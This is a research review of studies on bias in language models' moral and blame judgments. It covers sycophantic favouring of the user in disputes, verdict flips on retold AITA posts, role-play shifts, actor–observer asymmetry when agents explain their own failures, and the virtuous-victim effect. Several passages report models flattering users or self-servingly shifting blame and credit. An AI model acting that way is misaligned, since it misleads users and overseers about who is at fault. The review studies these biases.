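Assuming that the attacker is to blame is a smaller problem. If Tolman provoked Larkspur with a series of dismissive replies, a reasonable judge could find Tolman worse. The ideal alignment is therefore not necessarily 100%. But the provocation is the same in every version, so it cannot explain why the verdict changes with the label.

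The annotations do not identify which participant the attacker was addressing, so the study cannot compare a victim labelled "Me" with an onlooker labelled "Me". All the conversations are in English and come from one website with its own customs. Three of the four models are small open models from 2024, and the fourth is gpt-4.1-mini, from 2025.

### Similar tests on other models

No one appears to have repeated this exact test on models released in 2026. The most similar experiment is in Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as loans, inheritances and shared flats, with a paragraph from each party based on the same facts. The model always saw both paragraphs, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side", and had to choose between them. They swapped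 the labels and the order of the paragraphs but kept the text the same.

Qwen2.5-7B, the only model in both studies, favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user on average, though it favoured the other party in a minority of disputes. Moving the "my side" label to a party typically multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose that party by more than 10,000. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, whose answers barely changed in the Wikipedia study, may have had an easier task, since one speaker there had clearly insulted another and nobody asked the model to take the user's side. The answer format could also explain part of Christian and Mazor's effect. The model had to reply "You" or "Them", so a preference for the word "You" would count as favouring the user.

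When told not to favour the user, Qwen remained strongly biased, while GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party. Showing each model the verdict it had given when the parties were called "Person D" and "Person Q" worked better, although some bias remained. GPT-4.1 accepted this blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

Not every model favours the user in every kind of dispute. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) asked four models to settle bets about facts between the user and a friend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral-Large leaned towards the friend. All four also tended to favour whichever answer came last, and the user gained most from speaking last. The attacker always has the last word in the Wikipedia transcripts, but this doesn't seem to explain why the attacker gains from being labelled "Me". The order is the same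 under every label, and the gain was slightly larger when the researchers removed the last comment.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 AITA posts. They gave each model every post twice, once with a request to comment on "the narrator's actions" and once as the user's own message. When a model criticised the narrator, it often did not criticise the user for the same post. The rate ranged from 27.7% for Claude to 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Changes in the opposite direction were rare, and Claude made none.

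These results suggest that newer models also treat the user more gently than a stranger. But the second version changed whose story it was and also removed the request for an evaluation, so the models may have criticised users less partly because nobody had asked them to judge.

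## Third-person retelling and judging in a party's role

Li and colleagues could not tell whether models were gentler with users because the story was the user's own or because nobody had asked for a verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) varied both the point of view and whether the prompt asked for a verdict, using 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025. Retelling a post in the first or third person changed the verdict in 24.3% of cases, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. Removing the request for a verdict changed it in 55% of cases.

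A researcher can also keep the story unchanged and tell the model which party to play. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with two models in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, and both shifted blame away from whichever party they were playing.

### Flips and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each post. Three contained trivial edits, such as an added sentence about unusually warm weather. Two retold the story without forum slang, one in the first person and one in the third, with the poster called "the main person". The other six changed a sentence or so to push the blame towards one side. Four models judged every version. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

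The researchers ran each original post three times to measure how much verdicts vary between runs. The noise floor is the share of posts whose three verdicts were not all the same. A flip is a verdict on an altered post that differs from the most common of the three original verdicts.

| Model | Noise floor | Flips after trivial edits | Flips after retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
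| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva are slightly generous to the models in concluding that trivial edits have no more effect than chance. GPT-4.1 flipped almost twice as often after a trivial edit as its noise floor would suggest. The comparison also favors the models, because any one of three runs can break the agreement behind the noise floor, while a flip depends on a single new run. After a retelling, every model's flip rate is far above its noise floor. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts survived the trivial edits but flipped after a retelling.

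### How much of this is point of view

Retelling the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling them in the first person changed 21.3%. The 21.3% is odd because the posts were already in the first person, so the retelling hardly changes the point of view. If the borrower had written "AITA for not replacing a mug that somebody left on a crowded desk?", the retelling would be "Am I at fault for not replacing it?", with the borrower still speaking. Most of the changes in verdict must therefore come from something other than who tells the story.

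The change in the question's wording is a likely cause of the different verdicts. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and asked for one of its verdicts, such as NTA, while the prompt for the retold posts asked about an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "Not_At_Fault". With the second prompt, the models may have given a more general opinion instead of imitating the forum's readers. This would fit the results, in which verdicts against one party alone became rarer and verdicts against everyone or no one became more common.

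The rewriting may also have contributed. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. However, one reviewer marked unintended changes in 19 of them, and the other in 8.

The six-point difference between the two retellings is the study's closest measure of the effect of removing "I". It is rough because the third-person version also refers to people by roles such as "the friend" and generally sounds more formal.

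Many flips did not change whether the narrator was blamed. For example, a change from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" still clears the narrator. About 55% of the flips after a retelling, or roughly 13% of all retellings, did change whether the narrator received any blame. Of these flips, 1,852 went against the narrator and 1,254 went in the narrator's favour.

This imbalance could arise if models favour whoever narrates and the retelling removed that advantage. But the published totals combine the two retellings, and the first-person one is still told by the narrator. Most of the original verdicts had also cleared the narrator, so more of them could move towards blame than away from it. Chance alone does not seem to shift verdicts towards blame. When the researchers repeatedly asked about a sample of the original posts, 15 changes went against the narrator and 20 went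 in the narrator's favour.

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) ran a cleaner test of grammatical person in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. They took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", replaced the subject with others such as "you", "she" and "they", and asked nine models whether each version was fair or unfair. Most models called the third-person versions fair most often and the second-person versions least often. Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine, called third-person versions fair 5.3 percentage points more often than first-person ones.

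So "I" was a slight disadvantage, the opposite of what a narrator-favouring effect would predict. But the sentences are claims about what somebody deserves, which may sound self-serving when people make them for themselves. They also involve no quarrel and usually no harm. The results still show that a pronoun can change a verdict when the question stays the same, and not always in the speaker's favour.

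### Speaking in one's own defence

Three of the six persuasive edits were meant to clear the narrator. One of these, which made the narrator say they had done nothing wrong, instead raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 points.

In one post, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted tea, because caffeine had often made her very anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. After Gemini replaced his closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

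Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. But Gemini also had instructions to remove any sentence that contradicted the one it added, and in another post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". The models may have been reacting to the missing doubt or remorse as much as to the added confidence. Adding the defence while keeping the remorse would separate the two effects.

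*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of models acting as jurors, reports that a statement from the defendant tended to make the verdict more severe, often because the simulated jurors took remorse as evidence of guilt. Twelve American volunteers who judged 25 of the cases also tended to be more severe after a statement, and often gave the same reason. The group was very small, but this suggests that people may react as the models did.

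The most effective way to shift blame onto the other party was to add that they had behaved like this before. In the mug quarrel, the owner does this by mentioning other things that came back damaged. Unlike a plea of innocence, a history of similar conduct is evidence, so a model that takes it into account may be judging well. The model could still be misled, because it cannot check whether the history is true.

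Victims tend to recount earlier grievances, while perpetrators tend to justify themselves. If models respond favorably to the first habit and unfavorably to the second, they could favor victims in real accounts of a harm because of how victims tell their stories, even without a bias toward victims as such. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test this directly, because they did not record whether each narrator was the victim or the perpetrator.

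The opposite edits had more predictable effects. The strongest had the narrator say that other people thought they were wrong, which raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 points.

### Changing the question

The researchers also kept the story fixed and changed how they asked about it. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for an explanation first and then a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. Sending only the post, with no instructions, changed 55.0%.

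The first two figures are close to the 24.3% for retelling, and only the last is clearly higher. The samples also differ, because the researchers chose posts for these tests so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. This sample had many more posts where the models had blamed everyone or no one. Those verdicts are the least stable, and about half of them flipped across all the edits to the text, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other party. Changing the question would probably have a smaller effect on an ordinary mix of posts.

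Removing the instructions has such a large effect because a model that no longer has to choose a label tends to respond to a troubled person's story with comfort and practical advice instead of judging it. In the larger sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2% without the instructions. On the original posts, 21% of the free replies contained no verdict.

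Some of the 55% is measurement error. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free replies into the five categories, and it matched two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of a small validation set. It agreed with them much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. By that measure, removing the instructions still clearly shifted verdicts in the narrator's favor. The model stopped blaming 775 narrators and began blaming only 100.

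Models can therefore judge a narrator much less harshly even when neither the narrator nor the wording of the story changes, so the comparison by Li and colleagues probably overstates how much the speaker affects the judgment.

Reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions for 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. The figures were 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for V3. Discussion between models can also make verdicts unstable. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict when two models answered at the same time, but it often followed the other models when they took turns.

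### Playing the narrator or the opponent

Liu and colleagues used 131 AITA dilemmas in which human annotators were evenly split between blaming the author and blaming the other people involved. GPT-4o condensed each into a first-person story of about 200 words. The models then rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 (strongly blaming the author) to 5 (strongly blaming the others).

In the standard version, the prompt told the model to be an impartial observer. In the other two, it told the model to imagine being the narrator or the person opposed to the narrator. The story stayed the same, which avoids the lost facts that weakened the rewritten AITA pairs. Each score is an average over 100 invented characters, who differed in age, country, politics and other traits.

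| Model | As narrator | As observer | As opponent | Shift as narrator | Shift as opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.30 | 2.72 | 1.82 | +0.58 | −0.90 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3.83 | 2.71 | 2.28 | +1.12 | −0.43 |

Both models' scores moved in the expected direction in both roles. Playing the opponent had the larger effect on GPT-4o, while playing the narrator had the larger effect on Llama. The total distance between the two roles' scores was almost the same for GPT-4o (1.48 points) and Llama (1.55), so a comparison without the observer's score would not have shown this difference between the models.

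That difference is less certain than it looks because it depends on the observer's score, which changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two possible answers. Llama's observer score rose from 2.71 to 3.05. Measured from 3.05, its two shifts are nearly equal in size, at +0.78 and −0.77. GPT-4o's observer score fell to 2.59, which would make its shifts +0.71 and −0.77. Liu and colleagues report the reversal only for the observer, and the scores for the two roles might have changed as well. We can safely conclude that playing either party shifts the model's judgment of blame away from that party, by roughly half a point to a full point.

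The observer's score is not a truly neutral baseline, because the observer reads only the author's story. The model playing the opponent has to construct the opponent's version from that same story, which makes GPT-4o's low score of 1.82 more striking. The gap might have been wider if the opponent had supplied their own account.

These shifts could reflect accurate role-play rather than biased judgment, since the models were prompted to take a side's place. It is unclear whether they exaggerate the roles, because Liu and colleagues had no ratings from people asked to imagine the same roles, and the human experiments with imagined roles gave mixed results. A model that stands in for a party, perhaps in a rehearsal for a difficult conversation, could therefore exaggerate how far apart the two sides are.

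A role can also affect moral ratings when it has no stake in the outcome. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) compared ratings of fixed acts, such as breaking the law, under prompts that mentioned different occupations. Ratings were often more permissive than average when the prompt mentioned a judge and harsher when it mentioned a debt collector, although the pattern varied between models. Some of the shift in Liu and colleagues' experiment could therefore come from assigning any role at all. But the two parties' roles moved the scores in opposite directions, which suggests that much of the shift comes from taking sides.

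### Writing as the victim or the perpetrator

The magnitude gap is a difference in how serious a harm is judged to be, which none of these experiments measured. No published study seems to have had language models write or rate a victim's and a perpetrator's account of the same harm, as people did in the 1990 and 1997 experiments.

The closest study is *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* by Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026). They gave 2,000 news articles to GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked for a story of about 200 words in the voice of an assigned narrator. The twelve narrators included a perpetrator, a victim, a bereaved relative and a neutral observer. The instructions allowed the models to change the voice and emotional tone but not to invent facts.

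The two models that had not written a story then compared it with the article. They looked for changes to who did what to whom, such as a harmful act no longer attributed to anyone or an effect no longer linked to its cause. They also recorded whether each change made the perpetrator look less or more responsible. The table shows the results for five narrators, leaving out changes that the judges considered a natural result of the narrator's viewpoint. Some changes had no clear effect on how responsible the perpetrator looked, so the middle columns do not always add up to the total.

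| Narrator | Distortions about the perpetrator | Less responsible | More responsible | Share less responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 239 | 165 | 72 | 69% |
| Victim | 124 | 65 | 58 | 52% |
| Survivor | 44 | 33 | 10 | 75% |
| Bereaved relative | 79 | 30 | 44 | 38% |
| Neutral observer | 42 | 35 | 2 | 83% |

The perpetrator's stories were more lenient than the victim's, which is consistent with the human studies. But measured by the shares, the neutral observer's stories were the most lenient. In one observer's story, a report that a man had allegedly raped his former partner became a conversation that "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This wording doesn't contradict the article, but it no longer presents the man as the one acting.

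Comparing counts instead of shares changes the result. Each narrator told about 160 stories, so the counts are roughly comparable. Perpetrators' stories contained 165 distortions that reduced the perpetrator's responsibility, almost five times as many as observers' stories. They also contained many that increased it, which lowers the share that reduced it. Subtracting the distortions that increased responsibility from those that reduced it leaves 93 for perpetrators, 33 for observers, 7 for victims and −14 for bereaved relatives. By this measure, stories are more lenient towards the perpetrator when the perpetrator tells them than when an observer does, and less lenient when the victim does.

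Survivors don't fit this pattern well. They were also harmed, but their balance of 23 is closer to the observer's than to the victim's. The difference may come from the events, because each article had only one narrator. A survivor may have narrated an earthquake and a victim a murder, so the study never compares accounts of the same harm from both sides. Giving each article to all twelve narrators would solve this problem.

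The judges were also unreliable on this point. When a distortion of responsibility involved the perpetrator, pairs of judges disagreed about 66% of the time. Three of the researchers relabelled 18 cases in which the judges had disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. One accepted 15 of the changes, while another accepted only two.

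## Agents explaining their own failures

In the experiments so far, the model judged other people's conduct or spoke for one of them. An agent that has deleted the wrong folder has to explain its own action. If it showed the actor–observer asymmetry, it would blame the circumstances, while a second agent reviewing the same work would blame the first agent. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models by telling each one either that it had done the work or that it was reviewing another agent's. This asymmetry appeared in 5% to 29% of cases where the agent worked for a person, and in 23% to 31% where it worked with another agent.

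### Failures with two possible causes

The test needs failures that a reasonable judge could blame on either side, because a model that sees an obvious bug will probably name it in either role. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 200 such cases, which they call the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark. Half involve a person and an agent, and the rest involve one agent that plans the work and another that carries it out. The cases cover ten areas, including coding, translation and customer service.

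In one case, an agent asks another to "clean up the code" in a file full of unused functions. The second agent deletes the unused imports and functions and reports that it has removed 12 lines. It followed the literal request, but the first agent probably also wanted the program to keep working. The failure could be due to the vague request or to the second agent not asking what it meant.

Each model read every case twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. The system prompt set the role, and the record of events stayed the same. The model then had to choose between an internal cause for the failure (the agent's own mistake) and an external one (such as a vague request).

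The two answers can combine in four ways. The model may blame the agent in both roles or the circumstances in both. In the standard pattern, it blames the circumstances when it is the actor and the agent when it is the reviewer. The reverse pattern swaps these. All the cases are failures, the kind of event for which Malle's meta-analysis still found the asymmetry in humans.

*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) also has an "actor–observer" condition, in which a named observer explains why another person succeeded or failed and the model then gives its own explanation. The researchers measured how the model's explanation changed with the observer's race, religion, nationality or gender. The model never takes the actor's place, so the condition tests the effect of social identity rather than how one explains one's own conduct.

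### Standard and reverse patterns

The table gives the results as percentages. In the remaining cases, the model blamed the circumstances in both roles.

| Model | Human–agent: standard | Human–agent: reverse | Human–agent: agent blamed in both roles | Agent–agent: standard | Agent–agent: reverse | Agent–agent: agent blamed in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 23% | 3% | 42% |
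| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 72% | 23% | 10% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 79% | 23% | 5% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 83% | 31% | 8% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 74% | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 51% | 29% | 3% | 32% |

Random variation between runs, unlike an effect of the role, should produce the standard and reverse patterns about equally often. The standard pattern was more common for every model in both settings, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

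The standard rate minus the reverse rate is how much more often a model blamed the agent when reviewing the case than when acting as the agent. In the human–agent cases, Qwen3-4B blamed the agent 80% of the time as reviewer and 55% as actor, a difference of 25 points. GPT-5.1's rates were 99% and 95%, but its verdict changed in only six of 100 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. In the agent–agent cases, the difference ranged from 13 points for GPT-5 to 26 for Qwen3-4B.

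Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models show a smaller asymmetry but still show one. The evidence that it is smaller is weak. GPT-5 showed the standard pattern more often than the smaller GPT-5-mini in human–agent cases, and all three OpenAI models had the same rate in agent–agent cases. GPT-5.1 showed the pattern in 5% of human–agent cases, but this rate is hard to interpret because the model blamed the agent in nearly every case, which left little room for its verdict to change with its role. Its verdicts were more evenly divided in agent–agent cases, where it showed the pattern 23% of the time.

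### Blaming the agent and sparing the user

GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94% of human–agent cases. The paper leaves this result for further investigation, while the project page by Li and colleagues calls it a by-product of preference training. Neither describes an experiment that tests that explanation, such as comparing the same model before and after preference training.

The explanation is still plausible. In the human–agent cases, the external cause is often the user's own request, so blaming it means criticising the user. In the agent–agent cases, it usually means criticising another agent, and there GPT-5.1 blamed the acting agent in both roles only 42% of the time. The other five models' rates were also lower than in the human–agent cases. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites earlier research in which people kept more trust in robots that accepted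 responsibility for errors than in robots that shifted the blame. If the people who rate a model's answers react the same way, preference training would reward self-blame. This would resemble moral sycophancy, because in both cases the model tells users that they are not at fault.

However, the cases may also be slanted against the agent. GPT-5.1 wrote the human–agent cases under published instructions to make each request normal and valid but omit something obvious to a human, and to have a confident agent "happily fail". A fair judge could often conclude that such an agent should have asked a question first. GPT-5.1 was also judging its own cases, which may partly explain why its rate was the highest. Without human verdicts on the same cases, we can't tell how much of the 94% is excessive.

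Models also rarely make excuses for real mistakes, according to a small case study. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders, then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. A keyword search found that only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. Some of the 603 followed correct answers, but the three least accurate models, which were wrong in most sessions, gave only three such excuses in 341 explanations. The search could have missed subtler excuses.

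A model that accepted blame did not necessarily judge well. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, often to criticise its own reasoning. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models when they saw the answers without any context.

An agent might also blame itself because it has lost track of whose idea something was. In tests reported in *XYEval* (2026), agents used phrases such as "I think" more than twice as often when users gave them misleading advice. The agents often seemed to treat the user's bad idea as their own. An agent that did this could accept blame for the user's mistake even if its training had never rewarded deference.

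### When agents helped cause the outcome

The models in the benchmark only read that they had done the work, whereas in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents caused an outcome together in a foraging game. Each agent chose how much risk to take for a larger reward, and the average of the two choices determined both the reward and the chance of a predator attack. Afterwards, each agent divided the credit for a reward, or the blame for an attack, between itself and its partner.

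On a scale from 0 to 1, the share of credit the agents claimed was on average 0.031 higher than the share of blame they accepted. The difference was 0.081 among 764 people who had played the same game. The agents were therefore self-serving, but less so than people, partly because they chose an even split 74% of the time. The bias was mostly in the agent that had taken the greater risk, which claimed 66% of the credit for successes but accepted only 57% of the blame for attacks. Among people, mainly the more cautious partner avoided blame.

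All the agents ran Llama-3.3-70B, with assigned attitudes to risk. No outside observer judged the same outcomes, so the result shows a mild self-serving bias rather than a full actor–observer asymmetry.

An agent can also look defensive simply because it sees different evidence. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) had six agents handle successive steps of a simulated supply chain and introduced a defect at one step. When each agent represented a different company, GPT-4.1 mini correctly traced 37.2% of defects that began at other companies but only 6.1% of those that began at its own.

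Arslan found a simpler explanation for this than the agent protecting its own company. The agent at the step where the defect entered saw it in the incoming material, so it blamed an earlier step. Accuracy depended on position in the same way even when all six agents belonged to one company. The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark avoids this problem because the actor and the reviewer read the same record.

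### Training a model to check its first reaction

Li and colleagues also trained a model, ReTAS (Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis), to give the same explanation in both roles. The training required failures with known causes, so the researchers used questions about financial reports from the FinQA dataset and questions about databases from the Spider dataset. For each question, a system retrieved evidence and a model then tried to answer.

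The researchers labelled the cause external to the answering model if necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. A third label covered correct answers.

Suppose the question is how much a company's revenue grew between 2018 and 2019, but the system retrieved only the 2019 figures. GPT-5.1, which had access to the correct diagnosis, wrote two examples of how to reason about such a case, one as a defensive actor and one as a critical reviewer. Each example had three steps:

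1. **Thesis.** The model starts with the reaction that suits its role. The actor complains that the evidence is incomplete, and the reviewer accuses the actor of inventing a number.
2. **Antithesis.** The model checks this reaction against the evidence. In both roles, it finds no figure for 2018.
3. **Synthesis.** The model names the cause and proposes a remedy. Both roles conclude that the cause is external and that the system should search for the 2018 figures.

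The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B to imitate these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight answers to each case and the training favoured those that scored better than the rest of the group. The score was

*R* = *R*₁ + 2*R*₂ + 4*R*₃

where *R*₁ rewards the three-step format, *R*₂ the correct cause and *R*₃ the correct answer to the original question. No term directly compares the two roles. The score encourages consistency only because the correct cause of a failure is the same in either role.

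The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B. "Correct" is how often the model chose the right label, and "standard" is how often it showed the standard pattern.

| Version | FinQA: correct | FinQA: standard | Spider: correct | Spider: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three steps in the prompt only | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
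| Full ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |
| ReTAS without the reward for the correct cause | 65.5% | 16.8% | 56.3% | 27.2% |
| ReTAS without the reward for the correct answer | 68.2% | 15.9% | 58.3% | 22.8% |

Asking for the three steps in the prompt reduced the standard pattern by about a third, and training reduced it further. On Spider, almost all of the further reduction came from supervised fine-tuning. On both datasets, reinforcement learning without the reward for the correct cause left the model more biased than supervised fine-tuning alone. Rewarding an agent for completing its task may therefore not teach it to explain failures consistently, and could make its explanations less consistent. Removing the reward for the correct answer also increased the bias, which is harder to explain.

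Full ReTAS also answered the original questions better, with an F1 score (a measure of answer quality) of 72.1 on FinQA, compared with 62.5 for the untrained model in two roles. This makes sense because a model that correctly identifies missing evidence as the cause of a failure can search for that evidence.

These results probably overstate how much natural bias the training removed. The prompts for the two-role comparison asked the model to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some of the 22.7% came from the model following instructions.

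Training made the errors less one-sided, but ReTAS still changed its diagnosis when its role changed in 12.4% of FinQA cases and 21.9% of Spider cases. Fewer than half of these changes followed the standard pattern.

The 61.4% accuracy on Spider is weak evidence of skill. Of the 1,034 questions in the evaluation set, 672 had correct answers, so a model that always chose the "correct answer" label would be right 65% of the time if the researchers scored every question. On FinQA, always choosing the most common label would give only 42%, so the 71.2% accuracy there does show skill.

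Li and colleagues then tested the FinQA-trained model on the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark. In agent–agent cases, it showed the standard pattern 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the original Qwen3-4B. In human–agent cases, it blamed the agent less often than the other models did, and the researchers say it distributed responsibility according to the evidence. But GPT-5.1 was told to write the benchmark's cases without a definite right answer, so blaming the agent less is not necessarily fairer.

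### Cause, severity and role-play

The cause a model chooses does not show how serious it thinks the harm was. An agent might admit that it was at fault for deleting the wrong folder but call the loss minor, while the folder's owner considers it a disaster. The benchmark would record no asymmetry if the reviewer also blamed the agent.

The benchmark also lacks the victim's side, because its reviewer is an outside agent rather than the owner who lost the folder. Testing the magnitude gap would require severity ratings from both the agent's side and the owner's.

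The forced choice between two causes may also exaggerate the disagreement. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 81.1% of the 143 agent records in one collection contained more than one marked error, with an average of about four. If a failure has several causes, a model might assign the agent 55% of the responsibility when it is the reviewer and 45% when it is the actor, and the benchmark would count this small shift as a complete reversal. Dividing responsibility on a scale, as Okada and colleagues' agents did, would show the size of the shift.

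Role-play is a more serious alternative explanation. The models had not done the work, and a model told to act as a reviewer may look for faults because reviewers are supposed to. In the human–agent cases, GPT-5.1 also wrote the role prompts, following a template that called for a "helpful assistant" and a "QA reviewer".

The benchmark has no neutral baseline, so it can't show whether the actor was too lenient, the reviewer too harsh, or both. A third prompt could ask for the cause without giving the model a role. The researchers could also let the model carry out the task, then ask it about the failure with and without the reviewer's title. Job titles probably don't explain the whole difference, since *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* found that models rate actions more leniently when the actions appear to be their own.

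The asymmetry matters to people who build agent systems even if it is only role-play, because they often assign one agent to do the work and another to review it. When the two disagree, the cause may be their roles rather than the evidence.

An auditor may also repeat the mistakes of the agents it is checking. In Arslan's supply chain, a separate auditor model read the reports of the GPT-4.1 mini agents to find the step where the defect began. When none of the agents had suggested the correct step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% when it read the original documents. Deleting the agents' suspected origin from the reports raised its accuracy in these cases from 4.1% to 45.2%. But when an agent had suggested the correct step, the same deletion reduced the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

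## Sympathy for victims when the model judges from outside

A perspective swap cannot detect a constant bias towards victims. To find one, researchers keep the storyteller the same and change whether somebody suffers a harm, or who that person is. Models tested this way seem to favour victims. In one experiment, five models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale after a classmate broke her iPad. The difference for people in a similar experiment was 0.5 points.

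A judge who favours the owner of the broken mug might think better of the owner, blame the borrower more, or rate the damage as more serious. The first is separate from the other two, because a judge can admire the owner and still find them partly at fault. Only the damage rating corresponds to the magnitude gap, and few studies of models have measured it.

### A higher opinion of the victim

The *virtuous victim effect* is the tendency to rate victims of wrongdoing as more moral than people who behaved identically but were not wronged. *Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) found it in a series of 17 experiments with 9,676 participants. In the story used most often, a student called Sarah studies with classmates, and one of them looks something up on her iPad. For some participants the story ended there. Others read that the classmate later broke in and stole the iPad. Sarah behaves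 the same way in both versions, but participants rated her about half a point more moral and more trustworthy if they read about the theft. The average increase across six stories was also about half a point, and a story about a rape produced an increase of about one point.

Jordan and Kouchaki argue that people think well of victims because this motivates them to help the victim and punish the wrongdoer, which usually brings social benefits. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had publicly defended a way of working that allowed a manager to steal an employee's idea. Helping the employee would have embarrassed them, and the tendency to think well of the victim disappeared. A language model has no such social incentive, so if it shows the same tendency, it probably learned it from people.

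In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models a similar story, in which the student is called Lucia and the classmate breaks the iPad instead of stealing it. The scores combine ratings of trustworthiness and moral character.

| Judge | iPad returned | iPad broken | Virtuous victim effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
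| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |
| People (stolen iPad) | – | – | +0.5 |

The models' average is 1.1 points, about twice the human figure. Since no party tells the story, a narrator-favouring effect cannot be the cause.

The models' different starting scores make their ranking less informative. DeepSeek gave Lucia 8.2 before anything had happened to her, so its score could rise by only 0.8, while Gemini's could rise by 2.9. As a share of the largest possible increase, ChatGPT 5 Instant's score rose the most (82%) and Claude's the least (30%). The ranking is also limited because each score is an average of about ten replies to a single story.

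Jordan and Kouchaki found the effect only for victims of wrongdoing, not for victims of accidents. Theft is plainly wrong, but it is unclear from the shortened prompt that Liu published whether the classmate broke the iPad on purpose. If she broke it by accident, people might show little or no effect, and the models would differ from people more than they appear to in the table.

Liu also tested whether models give lower ratings to a victim who had at first consented to sex. In one version of a second story, a man assaults a woman at a party. In another, she consents and then asks him to stop, but he forces her to continue. Liu found that the earlier consent did not lower her ratings. But only the two ChatGPT models gave valid ratings for both versions, and both gave the woman the maximum of 9.0 each time. This ceiling could have hidden a difference. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave her 9.0 even when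 no assault took place.

The human benchmark for this test is also weak. Liu puts the human penalty at 0.9 points, which matches the difference in scores between two of Jordan and Kouchaki's stories, but those stories differ in much more than consent. One describes a violent rape in the victim's home. The other describes a man who keeps making advances after a woman asks him to stop, and doesn't say whether he assaults her.

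### Harsher blame when a woman is affected

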